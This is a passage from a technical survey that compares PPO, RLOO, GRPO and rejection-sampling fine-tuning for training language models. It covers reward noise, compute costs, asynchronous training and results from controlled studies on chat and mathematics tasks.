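Basic rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids this problem because its loss contains no ratio and doesn't use the token probabilities from generation time. It is more exposed to a different bug that Huang's team describes, because it applies the SFT loss again in every round. Many programs use the end-of-sequence token as padding and then exclude all padding from that loss, so the model never learns to stop.

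### How rejection sampling goes wrong

Rejection sampling has no critic or probability ratio, so it depends almost entirely on choosing the best reply. But the reply with the highest score tends to be overrated, an effect known as the winner's curse. If four replies are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be too high by 1.03 points on average. With 16 replies, it will be too high by 1.77 points.

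Ahmadian and colleagues tested this weakness by comparing RLOO with RAFT after adding random noise to the reward model's scores, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. The noise-free reward fell for both methods, but it fell much further for RAFT at standard deviations of 3 and 5.

A simple calculation shows why. Take two replies whose true scores differ by one point:

| Standard deviation of the noise | How often the worse reply wins |
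|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 44% |

At a noise level of 3, RAFT trains on the better reply 59% of the time and the worse one 41%, both at full weight, so most of the signal cancels. RLOO's advantages also become noisier, but they still average the true gap of one point, positive for the better reply and negative for the worse, so more samples can recover the signal. Real reward models also make systematic errors, such as overrating emoji, and averaging would not remove those from RLOO's advantages.

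A strong KL penalty can also change which reply ranks first if the developer subtracts it from each score before choosing. Suppose reply A scores 1.0 and its log-ratio against the reference model is 6 nats, while reply B scores 0.4 with a log-ratio of 2 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalised rewards are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so A ranks first. At β = 0.25, they are −0.5 and −0.1, so B ranks first.

Ahmadian and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β using a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and two replies per prompt. At β = 0.1, RAFT and RLOO drifted equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned more reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further, even though the penalty is meant to limit drift.

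The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests an explanation. At that policy, every reply has the same penalised reward, β log Z, because the better replies have become just likely enough for the penalty to offset their higher reward. RLOO's advantages are then all zero, so the policy stops changing. RAFT still selects one of the tied replies and trains on it at full weight. A larger β puts the best policy closer to the reference model, so training reaches it sooner and RAFT spends more of the run training on arbitrarily chosen replies.

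The third danger is overfitting, which occurred in Singh and colleagues' second round on coding problems. If only the best reply to each prompt is kept, 10,000 prompts yield 10,000 training replies, no matter how many candidates the model generates. With further passes over these replies, the model increasingly learns their exact wording. New prompts reduce this overfitting more than extra candidates for the old prompts do.

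### What each method costs

PPO's most obvious drawback is its memory use. In a common setup, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen network takes 2. With four networks of 7 billion parameters each, PPO needs about 250 gigabytes, excluding intermediate results. RLOO needs about 140, and the training phase of rejection sampling about 112. Even on machines with eight H100 processors, Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to main memory for their 6.9-billion-parameter PPO runs.

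The rest of the comparison depends on how the developer uses the samples. Here both methods have a budget of 160,000 replies, and rejection sampling keeps the best reply from every 16.

| Item | PPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Networks needed while training | Policy, critic, reference model, reward model | Policy |
| Networks that training updates | 2 | 1 |
| Replies generated and scored | 160,000 | 160,000 |
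| Replies trained on | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| Passes over those replies | 1 to 4 | 2 |
| Replies processed in policy training | 160,000 to 640,000 | 20,000 |
| Other networks that read each reply | Reward model, reference model, critic | Reward model |
| Can generation finish before training starts? | One batch at a time | For the whole round |

By a rough count, PPO does 4 to 12 times as much arithmetic per generated reply as rejection sampling. The count assumes that all networks are the same size. One unit is the work of running a reply through a network once, and training on a reply takes about three units. PPO with a single training pass uses 10 units per generated reply: one to produce it, three to run it through the other networks, and six to train the policy and the critic. With four passes it uses 28. Rejection sampling uses about 2.4.

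The difference in running time is smaller than the difference in computation. A model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished reply in parallel, so generation takes far longer than the amount of computation suggests. If generating a reply takes ten times as long as processing it, PPO is slower by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

A single PPO run on a small model is not expensive. Brown and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 75,000 replies in about five hours on four A100 GPUs. Huang's runs used a million replies each. The total cost rises when a team has to repeat such runs to find settings that work, and the cost per run does not include those repeats.

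### Training while generating

Rejection sampling can run generation and training on separate machines without any special method. In PPO and GRPO, each phase must finish before the other can start, so developers have looked for ways to overlap them.

*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training without using stale samples. It trains on finished replies while the generator is still producing others, and every reply in the batch comes from the same version of the policy. The paper reports substantially higher throughput with comparable results.

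Fully asynchronous systems train on stale samples. Lambert notes that this could make it easier to spread one training run over several data centres, because the machines would need to exchange weights less often.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, traced the resulting instability to the probability ratios. As the policy moves away from the version that wrote the replies, a few ratios become very large and those replies dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this:

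(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A hundred replies with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 4. On mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks, a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted rising noise in the updates. The team's method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline designed to minimise noise. The method remained stable with samples 128 steps old.

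Stability depends on the learning rate as much as on the age of the samples. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and S, the number of updates between transfers of new weights to the generator. They trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with no special correction for stale samples. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so a developer who doubles S should expect to halve the learning rate.

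Song's team also timed the failed runs and found that the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to 1 divided by the learning rate. Halving the rate may therefore make a run stable, or it may only double the number of updates before it collapses. A run that looks healthy after 500 updates may not have reached its limit. The team advises developers to find the stability boundary with a few coarse trial runs, then test the chosen settings over the full planned length. Experiments on the larger Qwen3-8B fitted the same timing rule, but with a different limit.

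*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) tested a method designed for stale samples and found that it matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has always used stale data. Two passes over 10,000 selected replies in batches of 128 take about 156 gradient steps, so the last steps use replies older than those in the 128-step test. Every selected reply has the same weight, so none can dominate an update through an extreme probability ratio.

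Song used problems whose answers a program could check, and counted a run as collapsed when its reward suddenly dropped. For a chat model, that test would miss failures like those in Huang's 1-billion-parameter runs, where the learned reward stayed high while the summaries became unreadable.

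## Controlled comparisons with learned reward models

Between 2023 and 2025, five studies each compared PPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using the same SFT model and reward model for both methods. Their results conflict. When the training prompts came from Anthropic's public dialogue data, results ranged from PPO leading by 9 points in win rate to rejection sampling leading by 31. The models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, and few later studies compare the two methods directly on chat.

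### One round of rejection sampling

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared training methods on everyday instructions, such as a request to discuss the causes of the Great Depression. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, then used the resulting SFT model to generate pairs of replies to another 10,000 instructions. Annotators chose the better reply in each pair, and the team trained a reward model on these choices. A further 20,000 instructions served as prompts for PPO and rejection sampling.

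The team ran the whole experiment twice, once with paid crowdworkers supplying the preferences and judging the finished models, and once with 13 simulated annotators, built from prompts to OpenAI's models, doing both jobs. To imitate human inconsistency, the team randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels.

The team ran one round of rejection sampling, which the paper calls expert iteration. The SFT model wrote 16 replies to each of the 20,000 instructions, and the team fine-tuned the model on the best ones. For PPO, they set λ to 1, initialized the critic from the reward model and tuned the KL coefficient separately for human and simulated feedback. Reply quality peaked after only 40 to 80 PPO steps of 512 replies each. The judges then compared each model's replies to 805 test instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

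| Method | Win rate, human feedback | Win rate, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling (no training) | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT model | 44.3% | 36.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 or 1.8 points, the typical chance error from testing on a limited number of prompts. The difference between two figures has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a difference of less than about 4.8 points could easily be due to chance. With human feedback, PPO's 9.4-point lead over expert iteration is well above that threshold, while expert iteration's 1.4-point gain over the SFT model is indistinguishable from zero. PPO's lead over best-of-1024 sampling is below the threshold in both columns.

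The reward model selected good replies, but fine-tuning on them did not transfer the benefit to the model. With human feedback, best-of-16 sampling won 51% of comparisons, about 5 points more than the model trained on best-of-16 replies (expert iteration). The trained model only partly matched the length of those replies, averaging 458 characters per reply, compared with 565 for best-of-16 sampling and 278 for the SFT model.

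Dubois and colleagues also fine-tuned the SFT model on the reply that crowdworkers had preferred in each original pair. This amounts to rejection sampling with two replies per prompt and a human in place of the reward model. The win rate fell to 37.9%, below the SFT model's.

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *RS-DPO* and got a split result. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 9,000 conversations and then trained it on one of two sets of prompts: 10,300 from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, many with several turns, or 12,193 single questions from the WebGPT project. Rejection sampling again meant one round of best-of-16.

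To fit PPO into memory, the team stored the policy and reward model in 8-bit form and used LoRA, which freezes a network's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The PPO runs used β = 0.2 and lasted 150 to 200 steps with batches of 64. The main reward model, from the Open Assistant project, had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on a broad mix of preference data. For the WebGPT prompts, the team also tried a reward model trained only on WebGPT comparisons.

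GPT-4 judged the results on two tests. AlpacaEval, run here on 300 questions, measures the win rate against Davinci003, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Prompts | Reward model | PPO, AlpacaEval | Rejection sampling, AlpacaEval | PPO, MT-Bench | Rejection sampling, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | Broad | 69.2% | 60.2% | 5.22 | 4.84 |
| WebGPT | Broad | 69.8% | 71.0% | 5.11 | 5.23 |
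| WebGPT | WebGPT only | 65.2% | 68.2% | 4.95 | 5.15 |

The SFT model scored 60.2% and 5.12. On AlpacaEval, the standard error of a difference between two methods is just under 4 points, so PPO's lead on the dialogue prompts is probably real, while rejection sampling's leads on the WebGPT prompts may be due to chance.

With the broad reward model, changing the prompts hardly affected PPO's win rate but raised rejection sampling's gain from zero to 11 points. Khaki and colleagues attribute rejection sampling's weak results to overfitting and to discarding 15 of every 16 replies. The method had both problems to the same degree with the WebGPT prompts, yet it did well there, so the cause remains unclear.

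They did test whether discarding replies loses useful information. From the same 16 candidates per prompt, they paired the best reply with the worst and trained on the pairs with DPO. On the dialogue prompts, this won 72.5% of comparisons, 12 points more than fine-tuning on the best replies alone. On WebGPT prompts with the narrower reward model, it won 69.2%, compared with 68.2% for fine-tuning on the best replies. The worst replies thus held useful information for the dialogue prompts but almost none for the WebGPT prompts. The team's full method, RS-DPO, keeps every pair whose scores differ by more than a threshold. At its best setting, it won 79.7% of comparisons on the dialogue prompts, well ahead of PPO.

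### Rejection sampling with fresh replies

Rejection sampling looks much better in the studies that repeated the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a 3-billion-parameter reward model that matched human preferences about 75% of the time. In each round of RAFT, their rejection-sampling method, the current model generated 8, 16 or 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts. With 32 replies per prompt, the reward levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds.

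The team ran PPO with three KL coefficients and two learning rates but did not change the library's sampling settings. Full PPO training did not fit on their eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, so they trained PPO with LoRA, while RAFT updated every weight. The table gives the average reward on held-out prompts and the perplexity of human-preferred replies (lower perplexity is better).

| Method | Reward | Perplexity |
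|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| RAFT, 8 replies per prompt | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, 32 replies per prompt | 2.29 | 4.03 |

PPO with the weaker penalty earned about the same reward as RAFT with eight replies, and less than RAFT with 32. RAFT worsened perplexity less than PPO did at either setting. It also finished sooner, taking 5 to 7 hours compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO setting. In Dubois's study, PPO was faster, taking under 2 hours, while expert iteration took 4 to 5 hours, most of it spent on sampling.

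Seven people then compared replies to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RAFT with 32 replies to PPO with β = 0.1 by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. Against PPO with β = 0.05, RAFT won by 44 to 32, with 24 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Lowering PPO's penalty therefore reduced RAFT's clear lead to one that could be due to chance.

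Ahmadian and colleagues sampled new replies even more often, taking only two gradient steps per batch. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. They initialised each reward model from the SFT model. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies to 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries or preferred replies in the datasets. Their "vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ = 1 and without the probability ratio and clipping.

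| Method | Replies per prompt | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, Pythia dialogue | Win rate, Llama dialogue | Tokens per reply, Llama dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 1 | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
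| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |

RAFT with four replies beat PPO in all three settings, by 5.6, 12.9 and 31.3 points. But RLOO with four replies, which is also a reinforcement learning method, did at least as well as RAFT in each. The standard error of a difference is about 2 points, so RLOO's lead over RAFT is clear for summaries and negligible for Llama dialogue. Excluding PPO, reinforcement learning did slightly better than rejection sampling.

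### Seventeen algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs for *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, arguing that most new methods are compared with few and inconsistent baselines. They ran the tests on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, using Gemma models with 2 billion parameters for both the policy and the reward model. One of the algorithms is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which they call "best-of-N cloning".

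For each algorithm, the team ran a grid search over three settings, with three values each. Two of the settings were always the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty. The third was N (2, 4 or 8) for best-of-N cloning and the sampling temperature (1, 1.5 or 2) for PPO. The team chose the best runs by reward and by word overlap with reference texts, then used two Gemma models as judges to compare those runs with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

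| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |

The 3,500 runs went into the search for good settings, and each figure in the table still comes from only 200 prompts. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is

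√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 points, and the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 5 points if their errors are independent. The 10-point lead of best-of-N cloning on summaries is therefore two standard errors, with a 95% range from roughly 0 to 20 points. PPO's leads on dialogue, of 5 points and 1 point, are ties.

Comparing many algorithms also produces some large gaps by chance. Seventeen algorithms make 136 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about seven pairs in each column would differ by at least two standard errors. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* corrected for this in its 100-run sweep and found that none of 20 DPO variants beat the original. It also points out that the benchmark by Spangher's team used only one model size, so it could not detect changes in ranking with scale.

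The larger judge adds errors of its own, since Spangher's team estimated its accuracy at 70%. Suppose it picks the wrong reply at random in 30% of comparisons. A model with a true win rate of w would then get a reported win rate of

0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w

On this assumption, PPO's 58% on summaries would correspond to a true win rate of 70%, and best-of-N cloning's 68% to one of 95%. Random mistakes would have shrunk a 25-point gap to 10 points. Correcting for them would also multiply the sampling error by 2.5, so the larger lead would be no more certain.

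However, under such a judge, even a model that always gave the better reply would average a win rate of at most 70%, and GRPO scored 75%. Sampling error could account for the excess. The judge may also be more accurate when one reply is clearly better, or may share some biases with the reward model, since both belong to the Gemma family. In either of these last two cases, the correction does not apply.

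Work from 2026 adds little to the comparison of these two methods. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports GPT-4 win rates for Pythia-2.8B. On summaries, PPO scored 57.3% and best-of-N scored 58.3%. On dialogue, PPO scored 45.5% and best-of-N scored 49.0%. "Best-of-N" usually means choosing among sampled replies at answer time, so these figures are weak evidence about fine-tuning on the selected replies. PPO did not improve on the SFT model on dialogue, where the SFT model scored 46.2%.

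Other recent papers that use learned reward models compare newer reinforcement learning methods with each other. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called DPPO, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLOO as its baseline.

### PPO's settings

The choice of prompts alone can't explain the conflict. Four of the five studies used Anthropic's dialogue data, and their results were a clear win for PPO, two wins for rejection sampling and a tie. The quality of the PPO baseline is a more likely explanation, and there is some direct evidence on this.

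In the table by Ahmadian's team, moving from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient raised the win rate on Llama dialogue from 32.0% to 52.3%, which removes about two thirds of RAFT's 31-point lead over PPO. Pythia's win rate rose by 7 points on dialogue and 3 on summaries. Turning off clipping had barely affected the reward in the team's other runs, so the change in λ more likely caused these gains. Dubois and colleagues, who found that PPO won, had set λ to 1.

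Better settings may not close the whole gap, because RAFT with four replies per prompt led the vanilla policy gradient by 11 points on Llama dialogue. However, RAFT drew four times as many replies as the policy gradient in that comparison. With two replies per prompt, its lead was 6 points on Llama dialogue and under 2 points in the other two setups.

The KL coefficient mattered too. Dong and colleagues' human raters reacted strongly when it fell from 0.1 to 0.05. Dubois and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.02 for human preferences and 0.002 for simulated ones. A team that reused a coefficient from another project could easily have missed the good range.

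Neither a large search nor full-precision training guaranteed a good baseline. Spangher's team tried 27 combinations of three PPO settings but did not vary λ, the critic or the clipping range. Their best PPO run on summaries used a sampling temperature of 2, which makes outputs far more random than usual. For best-of-N cloning on both tasks and PPO on dialogue, the best learning rate was the lowest in the grid, so an even lower one might have done better. Khaki and colleagues got a 9-point win for PPO on the dialogue prompts using a compressed model and LoRA.

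These experiments show that changing PPO's settings can shift its win rate by 20 points, which is more than most of the disputed differences. None of them compares the PPO recipe that won in Dubois's study with rejection sampling that generates new replies for every batch.

### Reply length

In all three studies that report reply length, the method with the higher win rate also produced longer replies. With human feedback, replies from Dubois's PPO model averaged 683 characters after 40 steps and 624 after 80, compared with 458 for expert iteration. Replies from Dong's RAFT model were 22% to 25% longer than those from the PPO models. In Ahmadian's Llama dialogue runs, RAFT's replies were almost four times as long as PPO's.

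In those Llama runs, win rate rose with reply length across all the methods in the table, not just PPO and RAFT, from PPO at 16.5 tokens to RLOO with four replies at 60.6. An answer of 16 tokens is a single short sentence, and GPT-4 was choosing the more helpful of two replies, so a model that had learned to stop early was bound to lose often. The KL penalty alone can't explain PPO's short replies, because RLOO trained with the same coefficient.

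Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers preferred the longer reply 62% of the time and a reply containing a list 69% of the time, similar to the 64% and 63% for their simulated annotators.

Length alone is not enough to win, however. LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning wrote the longest replies in Dubois's study, at 950 characters, but won only 6.5% of comparisons. The model trained on the crowdworkers' preferred replies wrote replies a third longer than the SFT model's and did worse. In Ahmadian's dialogue runs, DPO's replies averaged 104 tokens, but it still did worse than RLOO.

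Replies may also be longer because they contain more useful material, in which case adjusting for length would remove part of a real improvement. A fair test would compare PPO and rejection sampling at equal lengths, as OpenAI's summarisation team did for PPO and SFT, but none of the five studies does this. Tools for this now exist, such as AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. For the DPPO model in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the two were close, at 80.9% and 79.9%.

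### The number of replies and their age

Rejection sampling usually draws many more replies than PPO. The table gives rough counts for the three studies where they can be estimated, and a minus sign marks where PPO won.

| Study and setting | Rounds of rejection sampling | Replies it drew for each PPO reply | Its lead over PPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, human feedback | 1 | 8 to 16 | −9.4 |
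| Dubois and colleagues, simulated feedback | 1 | 8 to 16 | −4.9 |
| Khaki and colleagues, dialogue prompts | 1 | 13 to 17 | −9.0 |
| Khaki and colleagues, WebGPT prompts | 1 | 15 to 20 | +1.2 and +3.0 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, summaries | New replies every batch | 4 | +5.6 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Llama dialogue | New replies every batch | 4 | +31.3 |

In every setting where PPO won, rejection sampling had drawn roughly 8 to 17 times as many replies as PPO, so the number of replies can't explain PPO's wins. It may explain part of RAFT's wins in Ahmadian's study, where RAFT sampled four replies per prompt and PPO sampled one.

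Ahmadian's team tested how much each method gains per generated reply, using RLOO in place of PPO. For the same total number of replies, RLOO's test reward stayed above RAFT's on both datasets, and RLOO with two replies per prompt matched or beat RAFT with four. In win rate, RLOO with two replies led RAFT with four by 1.0 point on summaries and 5.5 on Pythia dialogue, but trailed by 1.1 on Llama dialogue.

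Extra replies helped RAFT more than RLOO. RLOO's average lead across the three settings was about 5 points with two replies per prompt and 2.4 with four. RAFT learns only from the best reply to each prompt, and the best of four is a better example than the best of two. Discarding the other replies may be acceptable for a developer who can easily generate more.

The table also shows that rejection sampling lost or tied in the studies that ran it for a single round and won where it kept sampling from the improving model, as it did over Dong's 10 to 12 rounds. This fits the theory, since a single round of best-of-16 can change a model only by a limited amount. But the two studies with repeated sampling also had weaker PPO baselines, Ahmadian's because the replies were very short and Dong's because only PPO had to use LoRA. Comparing the studies therefore can't separate the effect of repeated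 sampling from that of the weaker baselines.

The closest thing to a controlled test is *Is it RL or Data?*, which checked answers with a program rather than a learned reward model. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 10.9 percentage points below GRPO. Running three rounds, with fresh replies each round, closed 3.2 points of that gap, or about 30%.

An experiment by Dubois and colleagues shows, though it wasn't designed to, that fresh samples aren't sufficient to improve on the SFT model's win rate. Quark, another method they tested, used the same learned reward model as PPO and refreshed its samples as often, drawing a new batch of 512 replies at every step and training only on the top-scoring group. Its rewards rose during training, but its simulated win rate was 35.6%, against 36.7% for the SFT model. Quark chose its training examples across prompts, which favours easy prompts,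 so its failure may not carry over to methods that keep the best reply to each prompt.

Reinforcement learning also depends on recently generated replies. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* varied how many times GRPO reused each batch. With more reuse, reward rose faster at first, but updates became larger and less stable, and training collapsed for most of the Qwen2.5 models at eight or more iterations per batch. A study that trained reinforcement learning and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on equally old replies would handicap PPO and GRPO in a way that developers avoid in practice.

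### The judge

Researchers have tested the effect of the judge more directly than any other explanation, because changing the judge requires no new training. Dong and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare the same models. RAFT led PPO with β = 0.05 by 12 points among the human raters and by 41 with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 declared fewer ties, 3 compared with 24 for the human raters. The human raters also judged PPO to be much stronger against RAFT with β = 0.05 than with β = 0.1, while GPT-4 judged it to be slightly weaker.

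In Spangher's comparison, best-of-N cloning led by 10 points on summaries with both judges. On dialogue, PPO led by 5 points with the smaller judge and 1 point with the larger. The smaller judge had the same size and base model as the reward model used in training, so it was probably the less independent judge.

In Dubois's study, PPO led expert iteration by 9.4 points when humans provided both the training labels and the final verdicts, but by only 4.9 points when both were simulated. Across all the systems evaluated, the two kinds of feedback gave nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

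The consistency of the training labels had a larger effect. When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the noisy pool as both labeller and judge, best-of-1024 sampling beat PPO by a wide margin. Repeated labels from this prompt disagreed with their own majority 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the crowdworkers. Cleaner labels make a reward model harder to exploit, which favours a method that optimises heavily against its scores. The experiment tested only selection at answer time, so it does not show whether cleaner labels would also help a model trained on the selected replies.

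In all three studies, changing the judge altered the size of one trained model's lead over another but never reversed it. Relying on human judges doesn't settle which method is better either. Only Dubois's and Dong's teams used them, and Dubois's crowdworkers favoured PPO while Dong's raters favoured RAFT.

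## Controlled comparisons on tasks with checkable answers

If every training prompt has a known answer, a program can mark each reply right or wrong. This removes two sources of dispute from the chat comparisons. There is no learned reward model for either method to exploit, and the same program marks the finished models on new problems, so the experiment needs no human or GPT-4 judge who might favour longer replies. Any gap between the methods should then come from the update rule, the samples or the settings.

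Programs that check answers can still grade them incorrectly. In *ReFT* (2024), an early study of PPO on school mathematics, a model had to find the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. It calculated 172, which was wrong and not among the five options, but still chose the correct option and earned full reward. The first grading rule in *Is it RL or Data?* required an exact answer line and rejected answers in bold type. It marked 3,326 correct replies wrong out of 49,600 replies in total, and was replaced before training began.

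The clean reward also limits how far these results apply to chat. With right-or-wrong marking, rejection sampling usually keeps every correct reply instead of choosing between replies with nearly equal scores. Ahmadian and colleagues found that noise hurts selection more than it hurts RLOO, and these marks contain little noise. The policy also has little to exploit, so the KL penalty matters less. A method that does well here could still be the wrong choice when the reward is a graded estimate that becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point.

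### Expert iteration against PPO in 2024

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on short word problems. For expert iteration, the current model wrote 96 solutions to every training question. The team removed wrong answers and duplicates, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest, and repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising. PPO, run with LoRA, sampled four solutions per question in batches of 1,024 and made four passes over each batch. The table gives accuracy with a single answer per question, and its PPO results use a right-or-wrong reward.

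| Test and starting point | Expert iteration, 7B | PPO, 7B | Expert iteration, 13B | PPO, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after SFT | 48% | 44% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, no SFT | 31% | 32% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, no SFT | 58% | 44% | 69% | 51% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points. Expert iteration's lead on SVAMP is much larger than that. On GSM8K, only its 4-point lead with the 7B model is large enough to suggest a real difference, and that lead shrinks to 2 points against a PPO run that used a learned verifier as its reward.

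Expert iteration needed many more samples than PPO for its GSM8K results. After SFT, PPO reached its best accuracy at around 60,000 replies, while expert iteration sampled 96 replies to each of about 7,500 training questions, or 720,000 in one round. Both methods still took about a day, because PPO's memory needs forced it to use smaller batches. For models that started without SFT, the team cut expert iteration to four replies per question, which reduced its total to PPO's level but lowered its accuracy by a few points. At equal sample counts, PPO was therefore slightly ahead on GSM8K.

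The team also tried selection inside PPO, keeping only the highest-scoring replies to each question for the update. Most versions did worse than training on all the replies.

Havrilla and colleagues wondered why expert iteration did so well on these tasks when earlier work on human preferences had favoured PPO. They suggested that PPO's clipping and KL penalty protect against over-optimising an unreliable reward model, which is unnecessary when answers can be marked exactly. This is a guess based on other people's experiments, and the chat comparisons have since turned out more evenly split than it assumes.

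### Fresh samples without wrong answers

*ReFT* used an intermediate method, online self-training, to separate the effect of PPO's fresh samples from the effect of training on wrong answers. Offline self-training drew 100 solutions per question once, kept up to 10 distinct correct ones and trained on them. Online self-training drew new solutions at every step and trained only on the correct ones.

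The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, which solved problems either in words or by writing a Python program. The accuracies are averages over three sets of problems.

| Training method | Galactica, words | Galactica, Python | CodeLLAMA, words | CodeLLAMA, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.8% | 64.5% | 52.6% | 68.0% |
| Correct replies, drawn once | 53.8% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 71.4% |
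| Correct replies, drawn afresh | 55.5% | 66.3% | 53.4% | 71.4% |
| PPO | 55.9% | 71.2% | 59.3% | 75.4% |

Drawing fresh samples changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. Switching from fine-tuning on fresh correct replies to PPO added 4 to 6 points in three of the four columns and almost nothing in the fourth.

The wrong answers may not explain all of that difference, because PPO also had a critic and a KL penalty, which online self-training lacked. Online self-training also largely reused PPO's settings, though a loss that only imitates good replies might need different ones. It mixed the original worked solutions into every batch as well, so part of its training data was not newly generated.

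*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, found that fresh samples improved rejection sampling. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, sampling once from the original model and sampling repeatedly from the current one worked about equally well at first, but repeated sampling later did clearly better. This timing makes sense because the current model's outputs are still similar to the original's early in training. GRPO beat both methods, but it used a trained reward model while they used a right-or-wrong rule, so its lead can't be attributed to the update method alone.

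### Nearly equal scores with continual resampling

Xiong and colleagues tested rejection sampling under about the most favorable conditions of any of these studies. They trained on about 860,000 mathematics problems, had the model write new solutions at every iteration, and tuned each method's batch sizes and learning rate. Each score below is an average across three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

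| Method | Replies it learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Correct | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ (adds PPO's ratio and clipping) | Correct | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | All | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | All | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | All, except where every reply to a prompt ties | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO on the Qwen model and scored a point lower on the Llama model. RAFT++ beat PPO on both, and came within 0.2 and 0.8 points of GRPO. The averages have no error bars, so gaps under a point shouldn't count for much. Still, these results make it hard to believe that learning from wrong answers always helps much.

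The training curves differ more than the final scores. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed sharply, and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown coincided with a fall in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's next token is. A policy that keeps raising the probability of its own correct solutions soon writes much the same solution each time and has little new to learn from.

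Training on wrong answers is one way to limit the fall in entropy, and raising the upper clipping limit is another. Xiong's team raised it from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model, which lets a token's probability rise more. Entropy then fell less, and this version of RAFT++ did better late in training, still without using wrong answers.

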